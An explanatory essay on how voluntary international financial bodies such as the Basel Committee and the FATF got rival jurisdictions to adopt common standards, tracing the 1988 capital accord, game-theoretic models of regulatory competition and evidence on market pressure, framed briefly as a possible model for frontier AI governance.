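# How voluntary international bodies got rival jurisdictions to adopt common safety standards, and whether frontier AI could follow

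## The standard-setting bodies and what their standards require

International financial standards are common rules for banks, securities markets and payments. They are written by committees of national regulators, known as standard-setting bodies, which have no legal power over their own members. Individual governments are then responsible for putting the standards into their own law, and they do not always do so. Most large financial centres nevertheless say that they follow the standards, including centres that compete hard for the same business. This is relevant to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because the governments competing over it also have no authority above them that could impose common safety standards. How far the example applies to AI depends first on what these bodies are and what their members have agreed to do.

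### Four bodies

The oldest of the four main bodies is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany had disrupted currency and banking markets. By its own count, the Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own regulators), which hold 90% of the world's banking assets, according to its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*. The members' representatives are officials, not ministers. Germany sends a member of the central bank's executive board and the head of banking supervision at BaFin, the financial regulator, according to the Bundesbank's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*. The representatives decide by consensus. Under the Committee's *Charter*, it has no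 formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together regulators of share and bond markets. It began as a regional body, which eleven agencies from North and South America opened to the rest of the world at a meeting in Quito in April 1983. France, Indonesia, Korea and the United Kingdom joined the next year, according to *International organizations*, published by Poland's financial supervisor, KNF. IOSCO's members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, in some 130 jurisdictions, according to IOSCO (2026). A national regulator that wants full membership today must first sign IOSCO's agreement on sharing information. Unlike the Basel Committee, IOSCO can decide by vote. Each full member has one vote, and a simple majority of those present carries most resolutions. Losing a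 vote has little effect on a member, because IOSCO's by-laws provide that its standard setting is "not binding" and does not limit members' choices about their own rules. The by-laws allow IOSCO to suspend or expel a member only for repeatedly failing to pay its contributions.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the other standard-setting bodies but does not command them. Finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven created its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999, and the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) rebuilt it as the FSB in 2009, during the global financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, together with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the standard-setting bodies themselves. Members commit to implement international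 standards and to undergo peer review, in which officials from other members assess their rules, but the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) creates no legal rights or obligations. The FSB is a legal association under Swiss law, but under its articles of association (2025), its policy decisions are not binding and any member may leave at any time. Decisions need consensus, though silence counts as consent once members have had a proper chance to object.

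The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. The Group of Seven summit established it in 1989. It is the most political of the four bodies, because it answers to ministers, and its standards apply most widely. Indonesia became its 40th member in 2023, and regional sister bodies extend its standards to more than 200 jurisdictions. It too decides by consensus, and its *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) contains the same disclaimer of legal rights and obligations as the FSB's charter. The FATF suspended Russia in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stood when the FATF (2026) reported on its June meeting. Russia remained on the FSB's list of members as amended in June 2025.

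### From an agreed text to binding law

These bodies produce what lawyers call soft law, international rules that are not legally binding until a government puts them into its own law. The Basel Committee, for example, must publish a draft standard and invite comments, normally for 90 days. Its members then settle the text by consensus, and the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which oversees the Committee, endorses major decisions. Each jurisdiction then makes its own rule by a deadline the Committee has set, and only that rule binds banks. In the United States the federal banking agencies write the regulation, and in the European Union the Parliament and the Council pass the legislation. The Basel standard is a minimum, so members may set stricter rules. Under the Committee's charter, a member that cannot copy the text literally should aim for the closest possible equivalent.

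Basel III, the package introduced after the financial crisis, followed the same process, with more political ceremony than usual. The governors and heads of supervision announced higher capital minimums in September 2010, the G20 leaders endorsed the new standards in Seoul in November, and the Committee issued the texts in December. The leaders' endorsement made it more embarrassing not to follow through, but it did not change the rules' legal status. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee in Basel, still places final political responsibility for financial rules with domestic policymakers.

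Trade and foreign investment rest mainly on treaties, so governments can bind themselves in economic matters when they want to. The usual explanation for why finance relies on soft law instead is that soft law is quicker and more flexible and leaves technical questions to people who understand them. Banking supervisors have no power to conclude a treaty, which needs negotiators with authority to commit the state and, in most countries, ratification by the legislature. Each amendment may need the same steps again.

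Voluntary standards have a clearer speed advantage over treaties when they are revised than when they are first written. Basel I took about seven months from consultation paper to final text, but the Basel Committee describes Basel II as the product of almost six years of intensive preparation, which is not obviously faster than a treaty. The Committee amended Basel I in 1991, 1995 and 1996, each time without parliamentary ratification.

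Another explanation is less flattering. According to *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023), which draws on the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier, the large financial jurisdictions, their banks and their regulators all like an arrangement that restrains foreign competitors somewhat while leaving room to adjust the rules at home. The two explanations are compatible, because loose standards let supervisors fit rules to local conditions and also let governments quietly spare their own banks.

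Basel standards are soft law, so a jurisdiction that departs from one faces no legal penalty, and no tribunal will hear a complaint about it. Any pressure to conform has to come from elsewhere, such as investors, foreign regulators or the other members of the committee.

The loss of legitimacy is harder to assess. Zaring (2005), in *Informal Procedure, Hard and Soft, in International Administration*, argued that the real problem was unequal access, rather than the democratic deficit and bias towards the United States that critics usually complain about. Regulators in rich countries had fairly broad rights to take part, while developing countries had much less access. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* is harsher. It argues that closed procedures before the 2008 crisis gave large banks disproportionate influence over the text, and that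 countries outside the Committee had no say in rules they would later be pressed to adopt. The Committee widened its membership in 2009, at the G20's urging, and must now consult the public on its standards. Both changes answer part of the criticism, but most countries still have no seat.

### The capital ratio

Much of the evidence about whether soft law works concerns a single number. Capital, in banking, means a bank's own funds: chiefly the money shareholders have put in and the profits the bank has kept. It is not cash in a vault. It is the part of the bank's funding that the bank never has to repay, so losses fall on it before they reach depositors. The capital ratio sets it against the bank's assets, adjusted for risk:

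capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a percentage, its risk weight, and adding up the results. Basel I, the accord of July 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of this total by the end of 1992. It used a few fixed weights, including 100% for an ordinary loan to a company and 50% for a home mortgage. A company loan of 100 therefore requires 8 of capital, and a mortgage of 100 requires 4. A bank holding both has risk-weighted assets of 150 and needs 12 of capital. If it has only 9, its ratio is 6%, and it must either raise another 3 or cut its risk-weighted assets to 112.5. Cutting them usually means lending less, which is why banks care about the rule and why governments care what rule other countries' banks face.

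The weights were crude. Loans to a solid manufacturer and a shaky one both counted at 100%, so the rule gave a bank no reason to prefer the safer borrower. The remedy was to let banks measure risk themselves. A 1996 amendment first let them use internal models (their own statistical estimates of possible losses) for market risk, which covers losses from changes in prices such as exchange rates and share prices. Basel II, published in June 2004, extended this to credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. It also added two "pillars" to the minimum requirement, under which supervisors were to review each bank's own assessment of its capital needs and banks were to disclose more to investors.

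Internal models gave banks considerable discretion over their own capital requirements. Suppose the standard method gives risk-weighted assets of 100 and the bank's model gives 60. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank must hold 4.8 of capital against the same loans instead of 8, which frees 3.2 that it can lend against or pay out. The lower figure may partly reflect better measurement and partly the bank's preference for a low result, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much is due to each. The Basel Committee's own analyses later found a worrying degree of variability in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets, and at the height of the financial crisis many people outside the banks stopped believing the reported capital ratios.

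Basel III was the response, and it came in two stages. The texts of December 2010 required more and better capital, with an emphasis on common equity (ordinary shareholders' money) and extra layers above the minimum. They introduced a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights, so a model that understates risk cannot improve it. They also set liquidity rules, including one that requires banks to hold enough cash or easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. The second stage, completed in 2017, limited the effect of the models directly through an output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

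risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model result) and (72.5% × standard result)

In the example, the model gives 60 and the floor is 72.5, so the bank must use 72.5 and needs 5.8 of capital, not 4.8. If the model had given 80, the floor would have made no difference and the bank would have needed 6.4. The comparison covers the bank's whole book, so a low estimate for one kind of loan can stand if others are high enough. The floor limits the total benefit of using a model to a 27.5% cut in risk-weighted assets.

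Few other international standards are this exact. The Basel Committee also publishes 29 core principles for banking supervision, on matters such as supervisors' powers and early intervention. IOSCO has comparable principles for securities regulators, and the FATF's recommendations range from identifying who really owns a company to the information that must travel with a cross-border payment. An assessor can check a statute for an 8% minimum in an afternoon, but must use judgement to decide whether a supervisor intervenes early enough, and assessors from rival governments may reach different conclusions.

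### Agreement, adoption and compliance

Claims that "most of the world follows Basel" conflate agreement, adoption and compliance. Members of a body agree when they settle a text, jurisdictions adopt it when they write it into domestic rules, and regulators and firms comply when they behave as it requires. For Basel I the sequence was unusually orderly. The Group of Ten governors approved the accord in July 1988, members had until the end of 1992 to put it into effect, and in September 1993 the Basel Committee stated that their banks with material international business were meeting the minimum. Even in this case, the Committee was vouching for compliance that its own members were responsible for.

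After a standard is agreed, its adoption can stall, or jurisdictions can adopt only parts of it. Basel II and III are collections of separate rules, as the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption* points out, and a regulator can adopt some and not others. Countries that are said to have adopted Basel III may therefore have quite different rules.

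The gap between adoption and compliance is harder to see from outside. A bank might have company loans of 100 and capital of 8, in a country whose law copies the 8% minimum word for word. Borrowers will never repay 5 of the 100, but the supervisor lets the bank keep valuing the loans in full. The bank reports a ratio of 8%, and a review of the law would find that it meets the standard. If the bank recognised the loss, its capital would fall to 3 and its loans to 95, a ratio of about 3.2%.

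Reviews differ in whether they measure a standard's adoption, its effectiveness or both. The Basel Committee's country reviews compare a member's domestic regulations with the agreed text but do not examine how effective the member's supervision is, so a good grade is evidence only of adoption. FATF evaluations cover both the law and how well it works in practice, and in 2019 the FATF's ministers called it the first global standard-setter to assess both. The *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2024) acknowledged continuing gaps in effective implementation, and named supervision, the prosecution of money laundering and the confiscation of its proceeds among the areas that needed more work.

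## Why competing governments agreed on a capital rule in 1988

The Group of Ten agreed on a minimum capital ratio of 8%, even though each government had a commercial reason to ask less of its own banks. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors, so a bank that must fund more of its lending with capital has higher funding costs. Suppose shareholders expect 15% a year, and depositors and other lenders accept 8%. A bank that funds a loan of 100 with 3 of capital and 97 of borrowed money pays 8.21 a year for it, while a bank that uses 6 of capital pays 8.42. Economists dispute how much of this gap would last once shareholders noticed that the second bank was safer and accepted a lower return. But a fifth of a percentage point can decide which bank wins a large loan, and regulators in the 1980s worried that this was happening.

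Supervisors worried most about syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one large borrower. The big international banks competed directly for this business, and their margins shrank in the early and mid-1980s. *International Financial Regulation and Stability* (Jackson 2002), a speech by a Bank of England official, describes the fear that thinly capitalised banks were cutting prices and forcing the others to follow or lose customers. Banks also faced foreign competition at home. By 1986, foreign-owned banks accounted for 39% of lending by banks in Britain to the country's non-bank private sector. Supervisors feared "competition in laxity", in which each of them relaxes the rules a little to keep up with the rest.

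A strict capital rule also benefits other countries, because banks lend heavily to one another and a well-capitalised bank protects its foreign creditors. If one country's regulator imposes the rule alone, that country's banks bear the whole commercial burden, while the country gets only part of the gain in safety.

### A game with two regulators

A small example shows why good intentions may not be enough. Countries A and B each choose a strict or a lax capital rule. Each strict rule makes both countries safer, which adds 2 to each country's score. If only one country is strict, its banks lose business worth 3 to the other country's banks. Each country scores 4 if both are strict and 0 if both are lax. If A alone is strict, it scores 2 − 3 = −1 and B scores 2 + 3 = 5. The table gives A's score first.

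| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **A lax** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by being lax whether B is strict (5 against 4) or lax (0 against −1). The same is true for B, so both choose lax rules and score 0, although each would score 4 if both were strict. Promising to be strict does not help, because each country gains by breaking the promise.

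Now suppose that a strict country can impose a penalty of 2 on a lax one, for example by restricting its banks' entry.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| **A lax** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B is strict, A now does best by being strict too (4 against 3), as it would with any penalty above 1. If B is lax, A still prefers to be lax. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each country will be strict if it is confident that the other will be. Both can stay lax for years, with a payoff of 0, but once one commits to the strict rule, the other follows.

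The penalty may also benefit the country that imposes it. If keeping B's banks out wins back business worth 2 for A's banks, then A scores 1 by being strict against a lax rival, compared with 0 by being lax. Strictness is then A's best choice whatever B does. Only a country with a large market can rely on this, because foreign banks lose little when a small market shuts them out.

Economic theory alone does not imply that governments left to themselves will set their rules too low, although the example assumes this and it is the usual view. In a 2016 model, *Regulatory Competition in Capital Standards with Selection Effects among Banks*, governments acting separately choose higher capital standards than they would choose together, provided they care equally about bank profits, taxpayers and consumers. A high standard in one country shifts risk onto foreign taxpayers and reduces the supply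 of credit in the shared market, and a government acting alone ignores both effects. Several countries have gone beyond the Basel III minimums.

Bank capital was getting thinner in the 1980s, only partly because of foreign competition. Equity had been falling as a share of bank assets since the nineteenth century. Jackson suggests that markets had become more willing to accept thin capital because deposit protection and central bank rescues had grown.

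### From the debt crisis to the Accord

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not make the payments due on its foreign debt. International banks had lent heavily across Latin America, and many had too little capital to absorb the losses if other borrowers followed. *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation* (Genschel and Plümper, 1997) gives the fullest step-by-step account of what came next. Central bankers meeting in Basel declared that they would resist any further decline in capital ratios, but they gave up nothing by saying so.

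The IMF needed more money to handle the crisis, and many members of the US Congress disliked a contribution that looked like a rescue for the big banks. Congress attached conditions to the money in the International Lending Supervision Act of November 1983. The Act required the American banking agencies to set minimum capital levels, and it required the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital too.

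It was hard to persuade the other countries, partly because nobody could say how far apart their capital standards were. Britain had weighted assets by risk since 1980. By 1985 the United States required total capital of 6% of unweighted assets. Japan asked for 4%, or 6% from banks with branches or subsidiaries abroad, but those banks could count 70% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. In 1984 a working group in Basel found a way to compare national figures, and the comparison made agreement less likely. Swiss banks had capital of about 7% of assets and French banks less than 2%. Germany and Switzerland argued that their own rules were adequate and that the other countries should act. By early 1986 participants openly admitted that a common standard looked unlikely.

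The Federal Reserve was under pressure to act because Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks, had collapsed in May 1984 and Congress wanted safer rules. But the American Bankers Association warned that it would fight any increase in capital requirements that applied only to American banks. Its members were mainly concerned about Japanese competitors. Seven of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese, and their thin capital helped them lend cheaply. American bankers lobbied politicians to undo the increase already under way, according to *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura 2005), a thesis on Japan's part in the Accord.

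In July 1986 the Federal Reserve approached the Bank of England about a bilateral deal. They regulated banks in similar ways, and no large bank could ignore a rule that applied in both New York and London. They negotiated in secret and announced an agreement in January 1987. It contained a common definition of capital and a system of risk weights, and it covered commitments that do not appear on a bank's balance sheet, such as guarantees.

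Other members of the Basel Committee were furious at the secrecy. Britain and the United States invited them to join the agreement, with the implied threat that the two countries might admit only foreign banks that met its standard. In the terms of the example, two large players had committed to being strict and made a penalty believable without announcing one.

Japan was the next target, and the Federal Reserve opened separate talks with Tokyo while the wider negotiations resumed in Basel. Japan was already in a bitter trade dispute with the United States and did not want to quarrel over banking as well. Its banks also stood to lose a great deal of business in London and New York.

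Japan, however, won a concession. Its banks held large blocks of shares in other companies, still recorded at the prices paid long before, and share prices had since risen enormously. The final text allowed banks to count 45% of such unrealised gains as supplementary capital, a second tier that could make up no more than half of the total. This was less generous than Japan's own 70%, but it was still worth a lot. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000 needed 80 of capital. If it had 40 from its shareholders and past profits, and unrealised gains of 80, it could count 36 of those gains and would be only 4 short. Without the concession it would be 40 short. The arrangement also tied the strength of Japanese banks to the Tokyo stock market, which began to fall in 1990.

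By late summer 1987 the three largest financial centres had agreed, and the remaining members could join them or go without a common standard. Even Germany and Switzerland gave way, because their banks would have struggled to avoid the rule anyway. The Committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final Accord in July 1988. A threat and a side deal had largely settled a much longer dispute before the draft appeared, so those seven months make soft law look quicker than it was.

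### Why three countries were enough

A coalition of three will not solve every problem of this kind. Genschel and Plümper compare the Accord with an attempt in the European Community to agree on a tax on interest, which banks would deduct before paying savers. The attempt failed, even though the Community had much stronger institutions than the Basel Committee. The European Commission proposed a common rate of 15% in February 1989. Britain and Luxembourg objected. Germany had introduced a similar tax that January, but money had been leaving the country since the tax was announced, and in April the government decided to abolish it. Finance ministers dropped the European plan in May. Belgium then cut its own rate from 25% to 10% to stop money flowing to Luxembourg, at an estimated cost of 0.9% of national income in the first year.

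Genschel and Plümper trace the different outcomes for bank capital and interest tax to the size of the smallest group of countries that would gain from acting together even if no others joined. For bank capital this group was small. Large-scale lending depends on skilled staff, ready funds and the presence of other banks, and no international bank could realistically leave New York, London and Tokyo at once. Taking deposits requires much less. A saver who wanted to avoid tax in Germany could use Luxembourg, or Switzerland or the Channel Islands if Luxembourg joined a tax agreement. A useful agreement on interest tax therefore had to include the places that profited from staying out.

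Each country that joins a tax agreement sends more customers to the remaining tax havens, so staying out becomes more profitable. With bank capital, staying out became less profitable as the group grew, because lenders came to treat a low capital ratio as a warning sign. The negotiators did not foresee this. They saw the Accord as a safety rule that raised costs, and did not expect governments outside the group to copy it voluntarily. The rule's later spread therefore cannot explain why the first governments agreed to it.

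### Rival explanations

In *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), the political scientist Ethan Kapstein started from a problem all the regulators faced, which was how to keep the banking system stable without making their own banks uncompetitive. A common standard allowed them to do both, and the debt crisis gave them the same fear at the same time. This explanation fits Britain's quick acceptance of the American approach in 1986, but it fits the preceding deadlock poorly, because the members already shared an interest in stability and still could not agree. Kapstein also gave British and American power an important part in breaking the deadlock.

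Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, doubted that the members were pursuing a common gain. They argued that politicians propose international institutions to escape dilemmas at home, and sometimes intend them to redistribute wealth from other countries. American voters wanted safer banks, but American banks did not want higher costs. An international rule could satisfy the voters while making Japanese banks share the burden. In their account, agreement came only after the United States used its market power to rule out keeping the status quo.

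The bankers' lobbying and the implied threat support this view, but Switzerland's resistance does not fit it. Swiss banks already had far more capital than most and should have welcomed a rule that burdened their rivals. Tamura found that Japan's finance ministry wanted an international rule for its own reasons and used it to justify its policies and strengthen its position in domestic politics. The ministry's 1986 guidance on capital had been ineffective. The ministry's motives are good evidence against the idea that Washington and London simply forced Japan to sign. They are weaker evidence against redistribution, because Japanese banks could still bear much of the cost of a rule the ministry wanted.

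In *Capital Rules* (2004), the political scientist David Singer focuses on regulators, whom legislatures punish both when banks fail and when strict rules drive business abroad. In quiet times, a regulator can set a capital requirement that avoids both outcomes. A banking crisis raises the level of capital that voters want, and foreign competition lowers the level that banks can bear, until no national rule can satisfy both groups. The regulator then seeks an international rule. The Federal Reserve between 1984 and 1986 fits this account very closely, and the theory explains why the initiative came from the United States and not from Japan, whose banks were expanding. Singer's argument mainly addresses why regulators seek a common rule and explains less about why reluctant governments accept one.

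Like Singer, Oatley and Nabors begin with domestic politics, but they disagree with him about whether the Accord was meant to harm foreign banks or did so only as a by-product. The regulator Singer describes would be content with any rule that removed the disadvantage to home banks. The concession to Japan suggests that the Federal Reserve cared more about getting a common rule than about imposing the largest possible cost on Japanese banks, though the Fed may simply have needed the concession to get Japan's agreement.

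Daniel Drezner argued more broadly in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that international standards work when the great powers, meaning governments with very large home markets, agree on them, and that no international body can make up for their disagreement. The history broadly fits, since the talks stalled while the main financial centres disagreed and moved quickly once three of them had settled. But Britain counts as a great power here only because of the City of London, and Germany and France, which had larger economies, were on the losing side. Drezner's theory also doesn't explain how large powers that disagree come to agree, which in 1987 took both pressure and a concession.

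Domestic pressure seems to best explain why the Federal Reserve wanted an international rule when it did. Germany and Switzerland had resisted such a rule, and market power seems the best explanation for why they accepted it. Shared interest played a smaller part than the regulators' own accounts suggest. Shared interest still matters for compliance, because a country that joins mainly to avoid a penalty has good reason to comply as loosely as it can. Tamura found that Japan's application of the Accord fell short of the agreement's spirit throughout the 1990s, and attributed this to weak domestic institutions as well as unwilling regulators.

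### When other countries copy the dominant centre

In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Simmons (2001) tried to explain why some financial rules spread through markets and others only under political pressure. The argument starts with a dominant financial centre, the United States, often acting with Britain. American stock markets then accounted for nearly half of the world's stock market value, and the dollar was on one side of about 85% of currency trades. A country in this position sets its rules for domestic reasons and does not withdraw them when others object. Simmons therefore saw most of the harmonisation of the 1980s and 1990s as other countries adjusting to decisions made in the dominant centres, though smaller countries might have preferred not to adjust.

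When the dominant centre changes a rule, the outcome depends on whether other countries gain by copying it or by doing the opposite, and on whether their refusal to copy it would seriously harm the dominant centre. These two factors give four cases.

| | Refusal would do serious harm to the dominant centre | Refusal would do it little harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Bank capital: markets spread the rule, and an international body provides information and technical help | Company accounts: markets spread the rule, and an international body adds little but legitimacy |
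| **Others gain by differing** | Money laundering: the dominant centre applies political pressure, through a body that monitors and punishes if the harm has many sources | Information on securities fraud: little harmonisation, and a weak international body |

For bank capital, Simmons expected a weak bank abroad to endanger American banks through the loans between them, so other countries' refusal to adopt the rule would harm the United States. But those countries also had reason to copy it, because outsiders cannot easily judge a bank's soundness and a recognised standard reassures them. The dominant financial centre could therefore rely mostly on market pressure to spread the rule. This explanation fits the years after 1988 better than the negotiation, in which the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England relied on a threat and a separate bargain with Japan. Markets could not reward banks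 for meeting an agreed standard until the Accord had set one.

Money laundering does similar cross-border harm, but other countries profit by refusing to copy strict rules against it. The stricter American banks become about reporting cash, the more valuable secrecy becomes elsewhere, and the last few secretive countries can charge the most for it. Simmons predicted that such rules would spread only under political pressure, applied through a broad international body because launderers can move whenever a single country shuts them out.

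The United States first tried acting alone. A 1988 law allowed the president to cut foreign banks off from the American payments system if they refused to record large cash deposits and share information in drug investigations. The law achieved little, partly because the Treasury opposed it and officials feared retaliation against American banks. The FATF followed in 1989, with reviews of its members and sanctions up to expulsion. Progress was slow and contested, as Simmons's framework implies.

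In accounting, market pressure was almost enough by itself to get foreign companies to apply American rules. The United States required foreign companies seeking to list shares in New York to reconcile their accounts with those rules. When the carmaker Daimler-Benz did so, a 1993 profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. Companies accepted the embarrassment and expense because they wanted access to American investors. The United States had little to fear from companies that stayed away, so it did not need to build a strong international body.

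Securities regulators often need records from abroad to prosecute a fraud. Foreign regulators may refuse to share them, for example to protect confidentiality or because they dislike American investigations extending into their territory. Simmons judged that such refusals did limited harm, so she predicted little harmonisation and a passive role for IOSCO. IOSCO was passive, but regulators cooperated more than her framework implied. By the end of 1997, American regulators had more than ninety agreements with foreign counterparts. Simmons called this case the "most uncomfortable fit" and conceded that she had probably underestimated the harm.

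That correction points to a general weakness in the framework, which Simmons also acknowledged. It is hard to predict how much harm a refusal will do, so someone who sees heavy American pressure can conclude afterwards that the harm must have been large. The prediction about change over time is easier to test. If refusal had become more dangerous, cooperation should have moved from pairs of countries to larger groups. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after building up positions in Singapore and Osaka that no single regulator could see in full, and regulators began to regard shared information as a protection against wider crises. In March 1996, 49 exchanges and clearing houses and 14 regulators signed agreements to share information on their members' positions.

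## Pressure from markets: refused entry, investors and public lists

Simmons expected markets to spread the Basel capital rule beyond the countries that negotiated it. "Market pressure" can mean several things. When a bank wants to operate in a foreign country, that country's regulator (the host supervisor) can refuse to let it in. Investors can charge a government more to borrow. Banks can stop dealing with a country after an international body puts it on a public list. Only the investors are acting purely as market participants. Refusing entry is a government decision, and banks that avoid a listed country are often worried about their own regulators.

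### Refusing entry to foreign banks

American law makes foreign banks' entry depend on how their home governments supervise them, largely because of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Regulators in several countries closed BCCI in July 1991 after discovering massive fraud. Its holding company and one of its main banks were chartered in Luxembourg but did no banking there, and BCCI ran most of its business from London. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on the affair, quotes William Taylor, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, telling Congress in May 1991 that the Luxembourg authorities therefore did not supervise the group as a whole.

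Consolidated supervision means supervising a whole group, including its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a bank invests its 10 of capital in a subsidiary abroad, and each company lends 100 to customers. Two supervisors who each look at one company may both see 10 of capital against 100 of loans, a ratio of 10%. But the group has only the original 10 to absorb losses on 200 of loans, so its real ratio is 5%.

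Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act in December 1991. Gail, Norton and O'Neal, in *The Foreign Bank Supervision Act of 1991*, treat it as a response to BCCI and to the questionable American activities of Italy's Banca Nazionale del Lavoro. Under *12 USC 3105*, a foreign bank needs the Federal Reserve Board's approval before it opens a branch. The Board may not give approval unless the bank is subject to "comprehensive supervision or regulation on a consolidated basis" by its home authorities and supplies the information the Board needs to judge the application.

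The Federal Reserve quickly implemented the law with interim rules that took effect immediately, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Request for Comments and Interim Amendments to Regulation K* (1992). Banks already in the United States also faced the home-supervision test, and the Federal Reserve Board's *Criteria for evaluating U.S. operations of foreign banks* set out how the Board decides whether a bank that fails it may keep its American business. Congress softened the test for new applicants in 1996, so the Board may now admit a bank whose home authorities are still actively working towards consolidated supervision.

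A bank cannot pass this test just by being well run, because the test concerns how its home government supervises it. A bank that wants a New York branch therefore has a reason to lobby for better supervision at home. The test does not mention the 8% capital ratio, but the Board also considers an applicant's capital and often notes in its approval orders whether the home country's capital rules follow the Basel Accord.

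The European Union makes similar judgements through equivalence decisions, in which the European Commission finds that another country's rules and supervision in some area achieve the same results as the EU's. In parts of securities law, such a decision lets foreign firms serve EU customers. In banking, the benefit is mostly indirect. An EU bank that lends to a bank in an equivalent country can apply the risk weights for loans to banks. Otherwise it must treat the loan as one to an ordinary company, which usually requires more capital. Equivalence gives foreign banks no general right to take deposits across the EU.

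The European Commission can withdraw an equivalence decision or let it lapse for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2019 it let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges expire during a dispute over a broader treaty, although Swiss trading rules had not become weaker. Governments have less reason to adopt a standard if they may lose market access even when they meet it.

### South Korea and Taiwan

The political economist Hyoung-kyu Chey studied how much the fear of losing access mattered in practice by examining how South Korea and Taiwan came to adopt and comply with the 1988 Accord (*Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, 2007). Neither had helped write the Accord. If markets spread standards without help from governments, the effect should appear in these two cases.

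Chey found that regulators in both places adopted the Accord mainly because they worried that foreign markets might close to banks that did not comply. In Taiwan this worry probably began before the American statute, since Chen (2015) connects the Accord with a 1989 amendment to Taiwan's Banking Act. Britain and the United States had already implicitly threatened exclusion in 1987.

This finding corrects Simmons's account. An investor who prefers safe banks has reason to check how much capital a bank really has, but a host supervisor may be satisfied if the home country has adopted the rule and its banks report 8%. A government that fears exclusion therefore needs to convince foreign supervisors, and may be able to do so without making its banks much safer.

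Chey's other main finding was that enforcement by the Korean and Taiwanese authorities was crucial in getting banks to comply. Chey's earlier doctoral thesis, *Compliance with international regulatory regimes* (2006), examined compliance in Korea, Taiwan and Japan from 1988 to 2003. All three formally complied for most of that period, but their regulators often adjusted how they applied the Accord in ways that let banks report the right number but defeated the Accord's purpose. Chey calls this cosmetic compliance, and other writers call it mock compliance.

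Japan's compliance was cosmetic throughout. Taiwan complied in substance in the early 1990s, and Korea from the late 1990s. Foreign and market pressure helped produce formal compliance in all three, but Chey found that neither was effective in producing substantive compliance. That required domestic enforcement, which depended on how independent the regulator was, who would bear the costs at home, and whether the authorities could cope with banks that openly failed to meet the standard. In a later book, Chey described Taiwan's effective compliance as weakening over time.

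Three countries are a small sample, and it is hard to establish why officials acted. A regulator who already wants a strict rule can use the threat of foreign exclusion to win an argument at home, much as Tamura found that Japan's finance ministry used the international rule. Korea's improvement also came after its 1997 financial crisis, when it borrowed from the IMF and reorganised its supervision. Outside pressure may therefore have changed Korea's domestic institutions, and so contributed more to real compliance than Chey's division between foreign and domestic causes suggests.

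### Whether investors reward published assessments

Investors could reward countries that meet international standards with lower interest rates, if they knew which countries met them. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank began publishing Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes, which compare a country's institutions with international standards. The report on banking supervision covers both the written rules and their enforcement, on subjects such as capital, the treatment of bad loans and lending to people connected with the bank. A government can decline to have a report written or published.

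The best-known test of the effect on borrowing costs is *Does Transparency Pay?* (Glennerster and Shin, 2008). It tracks the credit spreads of 23 emerging economies from January 1999 to June 2002. A government's credit spread is the extra interest it pays on dollar bonds compared with the US government. The paper examines what happened to spreads when a country published the IMF's regular review of its economy, published a standards report, or met the IMF's standard for economic data.

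Glennerster and Shin compared each country with itself over time, because well-governed countries may both publish more and borrow more cheaply, which would make a simple comparison of countries that publish with those that do not misleading. They still had to deal with the possibility that governments publish when they have good news, which would lower their spreads anyway.

Their solution relied on the IMF's schedule of reviewing most members about every 12 months, which it had set long before it allowed publication. Colombia could therefore first publish its review in late 1999 and Poland in early 2000, for reasons unrelated to news in either country. Glennerster and Shin predicted when each country could first publish, and used fixed characteristics such as its region and earlier income to predict whether it would. They then tested whether spreads fell at the predicted times, compared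 with spreads elsewhere.

In the simple comparison over time, an average country that made all three changes had an 11% lower spread. A government that pays 5 percentage points more than the United States would therefore save 0.55 percentage points. If its foreign debt equalled half the country's annual output, it would save about 0.275% of output a year. Countries that had been less open gained more, as did those with small debt markets, where private investors have less reason to do their own research.

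The calendar-based method gave a reduction of 50%, larger than the simple estimate. This is a reason for caution, because Glennerster and Shin had expected good news to inflate the simple estimate, so removing its influence should have made the effect smaller. They had no convincing explanation for the increase and stressed that the larger figure was much less precise.

A more serious problem for international standards is that the 11% covers all three changes. Only the standards reports directly assess matters such as banking supervision, and the evidence for these reports was weaker than for the other two changes. The IMF's calendar also predicted their publication less well, partly because the World Bank wrote some of them on its own schedule.

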